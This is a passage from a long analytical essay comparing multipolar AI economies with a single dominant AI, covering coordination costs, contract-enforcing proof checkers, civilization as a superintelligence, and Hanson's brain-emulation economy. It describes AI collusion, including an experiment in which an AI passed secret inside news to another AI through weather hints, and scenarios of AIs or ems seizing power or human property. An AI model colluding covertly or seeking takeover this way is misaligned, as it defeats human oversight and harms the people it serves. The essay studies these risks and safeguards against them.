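Dai replied that such a company could let its divisions work almost like separate firms, while a chief executive looked for the rare cases in which coordinating them would help. Shah objected that the divisions would no longer compete with other firms, so the company would lose a way to find out which ones worked well. Dai suggested keeping separate accounts and closing divisions that lost money, though he admitted it could be hard to tell how much a loss-making division helped the others.

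By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicting goals are the larger obstacle to coordination. Dai still had some doubt, because Hanson had said that even people with perfectly matching values can coordinate badly. Neither had measurements, which would be hard to get from human firms because no large firm has ever had a workforce with identical goals.

Dai also predicted that some countries might put all their productive resources under one AI and outcompete the rest. He acknowledged that many people in the West had once favored central planning because they thought the Soviet economy might outperform market economies, and that this was a warning about predicting the future from theory. Shah doubted that competition between countries would force the change, because a less efficient country does not disappear unless someone conquers it. Dai replied that such a country would still fall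 behind and have little say in the long run.

Even if every country did as Dai predicted, the result would be several centralized economies run by AIs with different goals. Copies of one AI can trust each other because they share a goal, but that gives them no reason to trust the AI that runs another country. These AIs would still have to merge to form a singleton by consent.

### Better coordination may first mean better trade

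Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, objects that the ability to coordinate comes in degrees. AIs can't merge now, and he expects them to get better at coordinating step by step. Control over AI would then concentrate gradually, so people could see it happening and respond before the harm became extreme. He also expects humans to hand over control when AIs coordinate only modestly better than people do. Until AIs can merge, those with different goals would have good reason to use laws, compromise and trade, which usually leave even the strong better off than war would.

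This is a good reason to expect a period of trade between AIs, and to doubt that a united coalition will appear without warning. It is weaker evidence about how the process ends, because gradual improvement could also lead to a sudden merger. In the earlier example, trading for 50 years costs the two AIs $150 million and verifying a successor costs $40 million. With $10 billion at stake, merging becomes the better choice when the chance of a fatal flaw in the successor falls below 1.1 percent. Verification could improve slowly for decades while the AIs kept trading, until one more small improvement made them merge.

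Trade can improve as well, and some recent research aims to make contracts between AI agents much easier to enforce. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, describe a system in which an agent must submit every action with a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. The agent does most of the work, because checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard.

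In the main example, a family's AI agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and allows the agency's agent to send the passport only to the consulate. The agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays it a commission. The Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel lacks the required rating, so it doesn't need to detect the conflict of interest. The Airlock pays the agency €300 only after the agency's agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the visa has been granted.

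Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's terms hold even if the agent is malicious. The proof assumes that the Airlock isolates the agent and that its models of the outside world are accurate. So far they have worked out the system for one agent under one contract. A superintelligent AI that owns factories would be much harder to isolate than a travel agent's software.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) takes a similar approach, using a short cryptographic certificate for an agent's actions without restricting how anyone builds the agent. Both proposals avoid the hardest part of a merger, which is finding out what the agent wants.

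If tools like these cut the two AIs' trading costs from $3 million a year to $500,000, trading for 50 years would cost $25 million. That is less than the $40 million needed to verify a successor, so the AIs should stay separate even if the successor is certain to be sound. Better proofs could also make successors cheaper to verify, but a merger requires proving much more. The Airlock has to check one booking against a budget and a list of ratings, while two merging AIs need a guarantee about everything their successor will ever do.

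## Civilization as a superintelligence built on voluntary exchange

If AI agents can easily make reliable contracts with each other, AIs with different goals can stay separate and keep trading. Some writers go further, arguing that nobody needs to build one supreme agent because human civilization is already a superintelligence that AIs could join as new members.

Mark S. Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann argued at length in a 2022 book that civilization is a superintelligence built on voluntary exchange. Duettmann's *Gaming the Future* (2024) introduced a simplified and updated version. The chapter on AI is *Welcome New Players*, from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies. The economist Glen Weyl made a similar claim in November 2025, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025). He said that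 superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system, and that picturing it as a separate machine leads engineers to build worse AI.

### How a civilization can be intelligent

*Skim the Manual* (Duettmann, 2025) takes a test of intelligence from the Agoric papers, which treat computing as a kind of economy. The test judges a closed box by the problems it can solve when someone passes problems and rewards through a window. A box of algae and fish can turn sunlight into chemical energy and do little else. A box containing an intelligent person can solve many more problems, and one containing an industrial civilization can solve vastly more again. By this test, civilization is far more intelligent than any of its members. No single person knows how to make even a pencil from scratch, but thousands of strangers who speak different languages can make one together.

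An intelligent civilization could still treat its members badly. The Foresight Institute chapter argues that ours serves its members because it relies more and more on voluntary exchange. Alice and Bob will trade her cow for his fruit only if she prefers the fruit and he prefers the cow, so the trade leaves both better off by their own standards. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. As evidence that such gains add up, Duettmann notes that about nine in ten people lived on less than $1.90 a day around 1820, compared with about one in ten in 2015.

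A trade is a Pareto improvement only if it hurts nobody else and both parties know what they are getting. A factory and its customers can both gain while smoke from the factory makes the neighbors ill. Duettmann accepts that pollution still damages health, so voluntary exchange alone doesn't guarantee that civilization serves everyone.

Alice and Bob also only have to agree on the trade. She may want to build a temple and he may want to buy a telescope. The book describes this as a great strength of civilization, which "never has to come to an agreement about any one thing". It says civilization has a tropism, a tendency to move in some direction as a plant grows toward light, but no utility function. The book argues that civilization's intelligence and safety both depend on this, because its institutions can serve many different ends at once.

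### Specialists and simple rules

Duettmann uses the example of sending a parcel to explain how specialists combine knowledge that none of them has in full. You give a clerk the address and pay. The clerk doesn't need to know that the parcel is a birthday present, and you don't need to know about trucks, aircraft or barcodes. Specialists likewise make requests of each other through a simple interface, and whoever receives a request works out how to meet it.

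The Foresight Institute chapter compares civilization to a computer running seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating system core reduced to a very small program. Each of the other programs does a narrow job. The kernel enforces a few fixed rules that let them cooperate without interfering with each other, but it contains almost none of their specialized knowledge. Property and contract law play the same role in a society. AIs could join as further specialists without anyone having to redesign the whole system. Nor would anyone have to collect everyone's knowledge in one place, as Hayek warned a central planner would.

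Unlike programs, which can't vote to change the kernel, the members of a society can weaken its rules. The book argues that a small player still gains more from everyone else's work than it would from breaking the system that makes that work available. A firm with 1 percent of an economy depends on the other 99 percent, which can also combine against it.

Duettmann adds that people keep to some rules because they expect everyone else to. Two armies may both stop at a river, for example, because it is the most obvious border. Such an obvious point of agreement is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling, and she thinks voluntary dealing is becoming one. Other arrangements include a way to correct violations. The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, named guarantor powers that had to defend the settlement if an injured party called on them.

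AIs would have to restrain each other in the same way. The engineer Eric Drexler suggested in the 1980s that AI systems could control other AI systems, as institutions control each other. People who employ an AI could also choose it carefully, inspect it, limit what it can do, reward good work and monitor the results. Each of these safeguards can fail, but according to the book, a combination should be much stronger because one can cover for another's weakness.

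### A constitution against the worst outcome

The book's political model is the US Constitution. Its framers tried to give each official only the power needed for the job, and they set the branches of government against each other. They accepted slower government in order to avoid tyranny. According to the Foresight Institute chapter, one could say that James Madison, one of the framers, saw large institutions as superintelligences and was terrified that their values would differ from those of the people they ruled.

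The framers tried to avoid the worst outcomes rather than find the best possible government, an approach Duettmann calls "depessimizing". Suppose one design for the future offers a 90 percent chance of a superb result and a 10 percent chance of permanent tyranny, while another is almost certain to give a mediocre result. Someone who follows the framers would choose the second. For AI, this means keeping several powers in balance instead of trying to build one system with perfect goals. The balance only needs to last until later intelligences can improve on it.

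The advice depends on which outcome is worst. The book advocates preventing a takeover by any single power "at all costs". Peter McCluskey, replying in *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), objected that human extinction would be worse than life under a dictator, even if the dictator were an AI that accurately reflected Vladimir Putin's goals. If rival AIs were more likely than a singleton to cause extinction, avoiding the worst outcome would mean favoring the singleton.

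### Two arguments against aiming for a singleton

Several states have nuclear weapons, and they may attack a rival to stop it from building an AI that could conquer them. The Foresight Institute chapter calls this danger first-strike instability. Suppose a state rates continued peace at 100, a war now at 40 and being conquered at 0. If it thinks the rival's AI has a 50 percent chance of conquering it, waiting has an expected value of 50, so it holds back. If it thinks the chance is 70 percent, waiting has an expected value of only 30, so it attacks. Because the decision depends on what the state believes and not on the AI's real chance of success, even a hopeless project could start a war if enough people believed in it.

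This argument resembles Hanson's warning about total war, but nuclear weapons make the consequences more immediate. It is strongest against a race that one side expects to win. A merger of all armed powers would not give any of them this reason to attack. A market order doesn't remove the fear, because a state may still suspect that one company is about to pull far ahead of the others. The book therefore also recommends that rivals monitor each other's weapons and that computers be made secure enough to withstand even a very intelligent attacker.

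They also argue that nobody can specify what a singleton should want. Philosophers have always disagreed about values, and new kinds of minds will add new ones. Evolution favored parents who looked after their children because this helped to pass on genes, but parents came to love their children for their own sake. Specialized AIs might likewise come to value things that were once only means to an end. A list of goals written before those AIs existed would leave out their values.

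This is a serious problem for a singleton that tries to direct everything, but less so for the kind Bostrom described, which enforces only security and a few other conditions. A market order has some of the same difficulty, because someone has to decide what counts as voluntary. McCluskey gives the example of Amish communities that refuse to put bright orange safety triangles on their buggies. Whether the government is coercing them by requiring the triangles may depend on whether the road is property or a commons. He also asks whether AIs would be imposing on humans if their waste heat warmed the Earth. A market order's rules can be much simpler than a full account of human values, but people still have to agree on them.

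### Newer versions for AI agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of specialized agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. In their example, one agent plans a financial report, another finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyzes them. A network of such agents might become generally intelligent without anyone intending it or noticing at first.

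Their case is conceptual, with no experiment. It rests partly on the claim that the best model is too expensive for most jobs, so firms will buy cheaper specialists that are good enough. That remains plausible, but their argument that individual models are too uneven to do everything has weakened. They cited time horizons below three hours for most models on software tasks. By November 2026, METR was measuring horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

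Tomašev and colleagues don't expect an unregulated market to keep such a network safe. They would charge an agent a fee for filling a shared database with repetitive text, which makes searches worse for everyone else. The fee would rise with the repetition, just as economists would charge the factory for its smoke. Agents would leave a deposit before taking on risky work and lose it if they acted maliciously or negligently. Automatic brakes would slow trading when activity surged, and other rules would stop any group of agents from gathering too much power. Somebody has to run these controls centrally, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might take over the controls.

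In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) write that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, that language let knowledge build up over generations, and that writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions handle tasks no member fully understood. Based on this history, they expect the next leap to come from billions of people interacting with even more AI agents. They therefore argue that developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. For instance, a labor department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination.

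Their evidence about AI comes from inside single models. An earlier study, which Evans and Agüera y Arcas wrote with others, found that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B simulate debates between different points of view as they work on a problem. Experiments that encouraged these debates showed that they contribute to the models' higher accuracy on hard tasks. Other models began to simulate more debate when researchers rewarded them only for correct answers. These findings are good evidence that disagreement helps reasoning, but they don't favor a market over a singleton, because one set of parameters produces all the voices and one owner can control them.

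Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, think a model debating with itself is not enough, because every side of the debate has the same gaps in training. They want teams of models with different training data and designs. They rely partly on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which gives conditions under which a diverse group can be expected to outperform a group of experts on a hard problem. When one member gets stuck, another with a different method can carry on.

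They also cite the history of research on stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and research on the bacterial explanation nearly stopped. A few dissenters kept pursuing it, and by 1984 there was strong evidence that they were right. A more uniform community might have dropped the idea completely.

Singer and Garzino Demo report no tests of AI teams, and they write about research, not trade. A single owner could get the benefits they describe by funding rival teams of deliberately different models. In one of their designs, a lead agent divides up a project and assigns the parts to specialists, much as a manager would.

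*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) discusses groups of AIs as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside larger scale, new kinds of AI and self-improvement. A market of agents might solve problems that no participant understands, while a centralized group might need few layers of management because an AI chief executive could talk to every worker directly. The paper expects different forms to arise in different situations. It leaves open whether nearly identical models can gain from teamwork as diverse people do, and it notes that AI groups today often gain from working in parallel rather than from specialization.

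Genewein et al. and Tomašev et al. both grant that copies of one model may coordinate unusually well. Such coordination would make a large society of AIs more capable, but it also supports Dai's prediction of huge organizations staffed by copies with one goal. A network of agents that buy and sell services might look like a market but behave like a single firm.

### Intelligence without a goal

The box test measures how well a system solves problems that someone outside sets for it. Civilization has nobody outside it, and its members set its problems when they decide what to pay for, so more of its effort tends to go toward what people with money want. It can also fail at something nearly everyone wants. Europe in 1914 would have done very well on the box test, but it still entered the First World War, which Duettmann describes as a trap in which both sides suffered tremendously and neither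 knew how to get out.

People who fear or hope for a singleton are mostly concerned with a different ability, steering the world toward a chosen result. Civilization has little of this ability. The book is right that a system with no goal can't pursue a terrible one, but such a system can still drift into a terrible result, such as an arms race that a singleton could have prevented.

Civilization is also superintelligent only compared with a person. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard for artificial superintelligence: a system that reliably does better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, while needing perhaps a tenth of the time. Such a system would outperform the organizations that make civilization so capable. We can't tell whether one could restrain the other just from calling both superintelligent.

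### How much of the record rests on force

Duettmann attributes falling violence and poverty to an increasingly voluntary civilization, but governments also contributed through compulsion. They tax people to pay for courts, sewers and schools, and many make schooling compulsory. Evans and colleagues include law and bureaucracy among the great advances in social intelligence, and both work partly by command. Markets and governments grew together over the past two centuries, so we can't tell from the poverty figures how much of the decline came from voluntary exchange.

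The US Constitution is an awkward model for the same reason. It set up a government with the power to coerce, and in 1787 it left slavery in place. Checks between the branches did little to protect people whom the law treated as property. The country abolished slavery only after a civil war.

The book claims only that civilization is becoming more voluntary, and it doesn't propose a world without force. Duettmann objects above all to concentrated force that nobody can check. This position is reasonable, but someone still has to enforce the rules, and a single enforcer without rivals would be a limited singleton.

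If several authorities share the work, the balance between them may not last. Duettmann notes that decisions in the United States have gradually moved from the states to the federal government. She adds that a 1976 exception for emergencies led to 35 active states of emergency by 2020, each of which the president renewed every year.

### Restraint between unequal powers

All these checks work only if each member is small compared with the rest. The Foresight Institute chapter concedes that voluntary exchange could break down if one entity became nearly as large as everyone else combined.

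The number of AI systems is a poor guide to how widely power is spread, because some of them may act together. Suppose 100 AIs have equal power and 60 of them are copies of one model. If the copies loyally serve 60 different owners, each has 1 percent of the power and 99 others can restrain it. If the copies share a goal of their own, they form a bloc with 60 percent of the power, more than the other 40 AIs combined. The book's argument therefore requires AIs with independent goals, which having many AIs, or even many owners, doesn't guarantee.

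AIs with different goals might also collude. McCluskey points out that the US Constitution works because politicians have a limited ability to collude, and AIs may be much better at it. The Foresight Institute chapter describes an experiment in which researchers gave an AI bad inside news about Microsoft and told it to keep the news secret. The AI was allowed to talk about the weather, so it mentioned clouds on the horizon. A second AI understood the hint and changed its investment advice.

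Drexler has proposed ways to make collusion harder. Developers could have many different AIs criticize each answer, so that a single honest critic might expose a deception. They could also give each AI only the information it needs and no memory of earlier tasks. McCluskey thinks the burden of these measures is bearable but doubts that a typical developer would choose to accept it. He gives these ideas a 50 percent chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution with superintelligent advice.

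Even if AIs restrain each other, this may not protect anyone much weaker. McCluskey compares humans to cats, which have been very successful at getting people to feed them and provide medical care. But people also cooperate to neuter cats, and cats can't influence that decision. The Amish are a more hopeful case, since they are thriving in North America among far more powerful neighbors, but they could not sustain their culture in Europe.

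*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* notes that very unequal species often benefit each other when neither threatens the other. This peace doesn't depend on a balance of power, but it could end if the stronger side began to see the weaker one as a threat or wanted something it had. Some critics of the book expect humans to fare no better among AIs than orangutans have among humans.

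## A competitive economy of brain emulations

Robin Hanson has described in detail a society in which ordinary humans live alongside brain emulations, or "ems", which are far faster and more numerous. The ems are the society's workers, and they rent computers, earn wages and compete for jobs. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) sets out the basic economics. Hanson returned to the scenario in the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky and in a 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, in which an employer can train one em to do a job and then copy it a million times.

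The book covers subjects from cooling pipes to swear words. Hanson expected it to be a useful guide to at least 30 percent of future situations if his assumptions came true, and to at least 10 percent overall. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes these figures in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) and says he can't think of another work of futurism with the same depth.

### What the scenario assumes

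Hanson assumes that people learn to emulate whole brains before they build any other AI that can do most human work. Scientists first learn how small parts of the brain, such as single cells or synapses, respond to their neighbors. They then scan one person's brain, record the state and connections of every part, and run the resulting model on a computer. Hanson compares this to moving an old program to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding how the program works.

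Ems therefore remain opaque. Their owners can copy them, save them, run them at different speeds and make small adjustments that work like psychiatric drugs. But nobody can write a new mind from scratch, or combine what two copies have learned into one mind. Hanson expects the era to end when people can do such things.

He also assumes strong competition. In 2008 he predicted that dozens of groups would try to build an em once an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He expected secrets to leak, and he found it hard to see how the first group could be much more than a year ahead. Without a world government or a powerful cartel, no group could take over.

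The researcher Carl Shulman disagreed in the same debate. He thought the first project would put its ems to work on improving ems. If an em researcher costs $1 an hour to run and a human one costs $20, the leader gets 20 times as much research for its money as its rivals. Hanson replied that this ignored opportunity cost, because an em doing the leader's own research could instead earn $20 an hour working for others.

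Hanson's reply holds if computers are scarce, since a machine that runs a researcher can't also run an em for hire. If the leader can rent another computer for $1 an hour, it can run both, and it has the advantage Shulman describes. That advantage lasts only until rivals learn the method, so the assumption of strong competition depends on how quickly secrets leak.

### How copying drives wages down

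Suppose an em earns $20 an hour, and its computer, electricity and cooling cost $1 an hour. A copy would already have the same training and could earn nearly as much, so an investor, an employer or the original em could gain almost $19 an hour by paying for one.

So people keep making copies. Employers fill their most valuable jobs first, so each addition to the workforce lowers the wage a little. When the wage falls to $10, a new copy still earns $9 more than it costs, and at $2 it earns $1 more. Copying stops when the wage is about $1, because another em would barely pay for itself.

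This doesn't require most people to agree to be copied on these terms. Hanson's 1994 example is an emulated contract lawyer who neither likes nor dislikes having copies of herself around. She agrees to a copy if it would consider its life worth living on what it could earn. If the copy can't afford a computer, it can borrow the money and repay it from its wages. Other lawyers who refuse to be copied on such terms lose their jobs to her copies. A few willing ems are enough to push wages down, as long as they can't conspire to keep them high.

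The effect on everyone else depends on how the economy uses the extra work. Suppose workers always receive half of output, the owners of land, factories and other capital receive the other half, and it takes four times as many workers to double output.

| | Ems at work | Hourly wage | Output per hour | Owners' half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 1 million | $20 | $40 million | $20 million |
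| Running cost of $1 | 400 million | $1 | $800 million | $400 million |
| Running cost of $0.50 | 1.6 billion | $0.50 | $1.6 billion | $800 million |

The wage falls by 95 percent, but the owners' income rises twentyfold because their land and factories now have 400 times as many workers. The ems spend nearly all of their half of total income on computers, power and cooling, so that money becomes income for the sellers.

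When hardware gets cheaper, as in the last row, ems don't get richer. At first each em has 50 cents an hour to spare, which makes new copies profitable again, so people make more until an hour of work pays for only about an hour of life. The benefit goes to the owners of other capital and to the 1.2 billion ems who would not otherwise exist.

In the short run there may be too few computers. If the economy in the table had computers for only 50 million ems, the wage would be about $2.80. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) points out that ems would then bid up the rent on computers until it equaled their wage. Computer owners would collect the extra $1.80 until factories had built enough computers to bring the rent down.

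Humans who live on wages would be worse off, because a human body costs far more than $1 an hour to feed and house. Hanson argued in 1994 that total wealth would grow, so people who owned a share of everything, including the firms that lend to ems, could stop working and still get richer. He advised people to save and to sell part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. If politicians had to protect the losers, he preferred taxing ems to banning them. By the wage argument, there would be enough wealth to compensate everyone, though not everyone would necessarily get a share.

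An em's wage can also stay somewhat above its running cost. Suppose a group of copies spends $50 million training one member, whose copies then work a total of 500 million hours. They must earn 10 cents an hour above their running cost to recover the $50 million. If each copy were free to make more copies, competition among them would push wages down to the running cost, and nobody would pay for the training. Hanson therefore expected some groups to decide centrally how many copies to make.

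### An economy that doubles every month

Hanson summarizes the resulting society in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016). Ems typically run about 1,000 times as fast as humans. Most are copies of the few hundred humans who make the best workers, and most live for only a few hours. The rest have useful careers of perhaps a subjective century, or about five weeks on a human calendar. They then retire to a slower speed, which costs less. The whole era may last only a year or two.

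As Hanson explained on The Jim Rutt Show, an em's computation can be spread over many processors, so an em can run faster by paying for more of them. If the cost rises in proportion to the speed, a thousandfold speedup costs 1,000 times as much per day, but each subjective hour of the em's work still costs the same.

Hanson estimates that the em economy would double about every month, while today's takes about 15 years. His first reason is that machine shops and factories can already produce machines equivalent to their own in about one to three months, and a slow supply of skilled workers has held back growth. His second reason, which he calls weak, is that farming societies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial societies faster still. Another jump of similar size would give a doubling time of between a week and a month.

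For an em running at a thousand times human speed, one month is about 83 years of subjective time. The em would therefore see its economy grow more slowly than people see theirs grow now, even though the growth would seem extremely fast to a human.

Speed also makes ems prefer to live in a few very dense cities and seldom travel between them, because an hour's flight would feel like about 40 days to the passenger. Long-distance trade shrinks too if the economy grows so fast that goods lose much of their value on the way. In 1994 Hanson calculated that an em running 260 times as fast as a human could have a body about 7 millimeters tall, and that billions of them could fit in one high-rise building with enough power and cooling.

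Hanson calls the short-lived copies "spurs". He cites research showing that mental fatigue lowers a person's performance by about 0.1 percent a minute and that rest restores about 1 percent a minute, so a worker needs about six minutes of rest after an hour's work. An employer can avoid this break by using a rested copy for an hour and then ending it, so Hanson expects many tasks to take about an hour.

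In an extreme version that Alexander describes, one em spends every day on vacation, and each morning its employer makes 1,000 copies of it that work for 24 hours and then end. Each copy remembers a life of almost constant leisure, but 99.9 percent of the employer's ems are working. Hanson thinks many ems would regard the end of a spur, or short-lived copy, much as people regard forgetting what happened at a party. Ems that can't accept it will be copied less.

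Humans live outside the em cities and support themselves with their investments. If $1,000 kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, it would be worth about $4 million after a year. The owner may be less well off than that figure suggests. Hanson told a commenter on the economist Bryan Caplan's review for Econlib (2016) that an em economy mostly produces what ems need to exist, such as computers, energy, cooling and communication. So the price of other things people want, such as a house by the sea, might rise along with everyone's savings.

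### What prices decide and what clans decide

All copies of one person form a clan. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* puts the number of originals at 1,000 and says each clan might have billions or even trillions of members.

Clans and firms deal with each other largely through prices. Ems rent computers, pay extra for speed, borrow from investors and sell their labor to firms. Hanson also discusses new kinds of markets that ems might use. One is the combinatorial auction, in which a bidder can offer one price for a package, such as computers and cooling in the same building. Another is the prediction market, in which people bet on future events and the odds help others make decisions.

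Hanson sees clans, the groups of emulations copied from the same person, as natural units for finance, reproduction, legal liability and political representation. A clan can pay to train one member and recover the cost from all of that member's copies. If investors refuse to lend to anyone whose copy has deliberately defaulted, every member has a reason to watch the others. According to Alexander, a clan could also advise its members on romance, since it knows how earlier relationships between copies of the same two people turned out.

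Coase's theory of the firm helps to explain the division. Copies of one em know a great deal about each other and have similar tastes, so they can settle many matters without a contract. They still need rents to learn how much other clans value computers. A member considering making 100 spurs to check a report can skip the negotiation it would need with strangers, but must still decide whether the result is worth the rent on 100 hours of hardware.

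Hanson's scenario is therefore a market order made up of very large clans. It remains a market order only if those clans don't grow into much larger groups.

### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman's 2010 paper argues that brain emulations (ems) would form superorganisms, groups of related ems whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's goals. Most of a superorganism's advantages come from being able to copy and delete members without objection.

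A superorganism can save a member at its most alert and run a fresh copy from that state for every short task. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. A superorganism can also try different ways of teaching a million copies, keep the best students and delete the rest. Its members can agree to limit their numbers and keep their wages up, which individualists could do only with the help of patents and courts.

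When ems earn subsistence wages, a small productivity advantage is enough for one group to displace another. Suppose every em rents a computer for $1 an hour and produces $1 worth of work in that time. If members of a superorganism produce $1.10 an hour, they can offer up to $1.10 an hour for each computer. Their bids push rents above $1, and ems outside the superorganism can no longer pay for the computers they run on.

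Shulman adds that a superorganism might be more willing to go to war than a society of individualists. Suppose a war would destroy the enemy but kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. Individualists would each face a 90 percent chance of death, while a superorganism could replace its losses by making copies.

He argues that people with suitable attitudes already exist. In a survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that someone survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who believes that deletion is death could also accept it for a cause, as soldiers do.

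Superorganisms would make a singleton easier to build. A government could test one loyal em thoroughly and fill its police force with copies, replacing each with a fresh copy before its loyalties could drift. Rival superorganisms could send joint teams of inspectors into each other's territory. They would be allowed to report violations only in short public messages, and regular resets would erase any secrets they learned. Shulman thinks ems would have good reason to set up such a system, because it would free them from competition that forces them all to make risky changes to their minds.

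Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that property, contracts and trade could provide most of the same benefits. An em can agree before it is copied that each copy will begin with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to live. This arrangement doesn't require the copies to love the group. Ems need property rights anyway to protect them from other clans, so applying the same rules within a clan would take little extra effort.

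He also thought that keeping values the same across a very large group would have serious drawbacks. Parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, and their values may change as they do. A superorganism can prevent this by restarting every worker from the same saved state, but then it loses what the workers learned. Suppose one copy becomes an excellent plumber and another an excellent surgeon. Nobody can merge their minds, so the superorganism must either let them diverge or rely on an em that is worse at both jobs.

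Hanson granted that workers who are copies of one highly trained emulation would coordinate somewhat better. He expected this to make organizations larger than today's, but far smaller than a civilization.

Both sides expect routine deletion, since Hanson's own scenario is full of spurs, copies that end after a few hours. They disagree about whether deletion requires the shared goals of a superorganism or only a contract. A contract must be enforced against a copy that changes its mind, while a superorganism needs constant testing and loses some specialized skill. Nobody knows which would cost more. Hanson's strongest point, about merging minds, depends on the inner workings of ems remaining opaque.

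### Who gets copied

Caplan thinks Hanson is wrong about which humans employers would copy. If employers can choose a few humans out of billions, he expects them to choose the most "robot-like", meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. Hanson bases much of the book on the inference that ems will do what humans do, so an unusual selection of humans would undermine many of his predictions. According to Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan*, Caplan thinks at least 90 percent of the details are wrong if employers copy such people and treat them as slaves.

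Caplan also asked why owners wouldn't use pain. Hanson answered that threats seem to work only for routine physical labor, and that fear isn't what drives the few hundred most productive people alive today. In a rejoinder, also for Econlib (2016), Caplan objected that research on motivation has studied workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly while fearing execution. Caplan admits this is one example, but it is troubling because the work was creative and highly skilled.

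Hanson wrote in 2008 that his conclusions mostly don't depend on whether ems are free, in debt or enslaved. The wage result holds even if they are enslaved, because a slave owner would also make copies until the last one earned only what it cost to run. Whether ems had good lives would depend on their legal status, though.

Alexander also worries that employers could alter the ems themselves. An employer could apply the equivalent of a stimulant to exactly the right part of an em's brain, with no body to suffer side effects, and could directly control its feelings of reward. He fears this would produce workers who never want to think about anything except the task in front of them, and he sees almost no difference between such a world and an economy of machines that trade with each other for no one's benefit.

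In *Alexander on Age of Em*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that human traits usually have a purpose. Breaks make people more productive, a wandering mind notices problems that a focused one misses, and friendship and love help people form useful relationships. He added that many of the people we admire most are workaholics, including Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a full-time job.

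This account is plausible for the first ems, whose minds nobody knows how to improve much, but it is less reassuring about later ones. If a change made workers 5 percent more productive but took away everything they enjoyed, ems who refused it would have trouble paying their rent.

Caplan's harshest criticism concerns growth. Even if ems exist, he gives the economy a one-in-a-million chance of doubling every month, because zoning, raw materials and hundreds of other things could slow it down. Hanson answered that similar obstacles didn't prevent the jumps to farming and industry. Caplan responded that to keep doubling, people would have to overcome obstacles faster and faster. His doubts are reasonable, but they don't affect the wage argument, which only needs the number of ems to grow faster than the demand for their work, so wages could still fall to subsistence in an economy that doubled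 every five years.

Slower growth would give humans more time to react, and so would slower ems. Caplan calculates that if each generation of ems has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance is about 40 percent in one human year. That figure implies about 100 generations a year, each lasting ten years of an em's life. With 25-year generations, the chance would be 18 percent. Hanson said he had offered only a "reasonable hope" that humans would keep their wealth, because ems would rely on the same legal and financial system as humans.

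### Machine learning came first

Hanson's most important assumption, that brain emulations would arrive before other AI of comparable ability, now looks wrong. AI agents already complete day-long software tasks, but nobody has emulated a human brain. *Welcome to the decade of Em* (Ozyrus, 2023) made this objection soon after language models became widely useful.

Hanson based his view partly on conversations with experienced AI researchers. In a talk on his book *The Age of Em*, he said they typically told him that their field had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability in 20 years. At that pace, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. Events have favored Alexander, who objected in 2016 that surveys of hundreds of AI researchers pointed to less than 50 years, and that engineers had built aircraft without first copying a bird.

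Hanson's *AI as Software Broad Analysis* (2015) proposed a similar study of a world with many competing AI systems built from ordinary software rather than brain emulations. In a February 2024 interview, which Metacast lists as *Is AGI Far?* (2024), he compared human brains with large language models and with legacy software (old programs still in use). The interview also covered why he calls the present a "dream time" and expects a return to a Malthusian world, according to the outline in The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming*.

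The wage argument also applies to any AI that is cheap to copy, perhaps more strongly than to emulations, because nobody has to find a human willing to live on $1 an hour. If a company publishes its model's parameters, anyone with a computer can run copies, and competition should push the price of the model's work toward the cost of the hardware. A company that keeps its parameters secret can charge more, much as a clan can by limiting its numbers. In either case, chip owners can charge high rents while chips are scarce.

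The book's details about daily life mostly don't carry over to language models, which don't need vacations or sleep and have no memories of a human childhood. In another post for Econlib (2016), Caplan wrote that he expected the difference to be small in practice, because he thought employers would copy robot-like humans anyway.

Shulman's argument also applies well to AI models. In a January 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he presented it as an argument about intelligent software in general. Developers routinely start many copies of a model from the same saved parameters and end them when a task is done. They can also train the next version on records of what many copies did, so a model can learn from a thousand different jobs without anyone having to merge a thousand brains. This weakens Hanson's best reply to Shulman,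 but it doesn't show that the copies share a goal of their own, which a superorganism would need.

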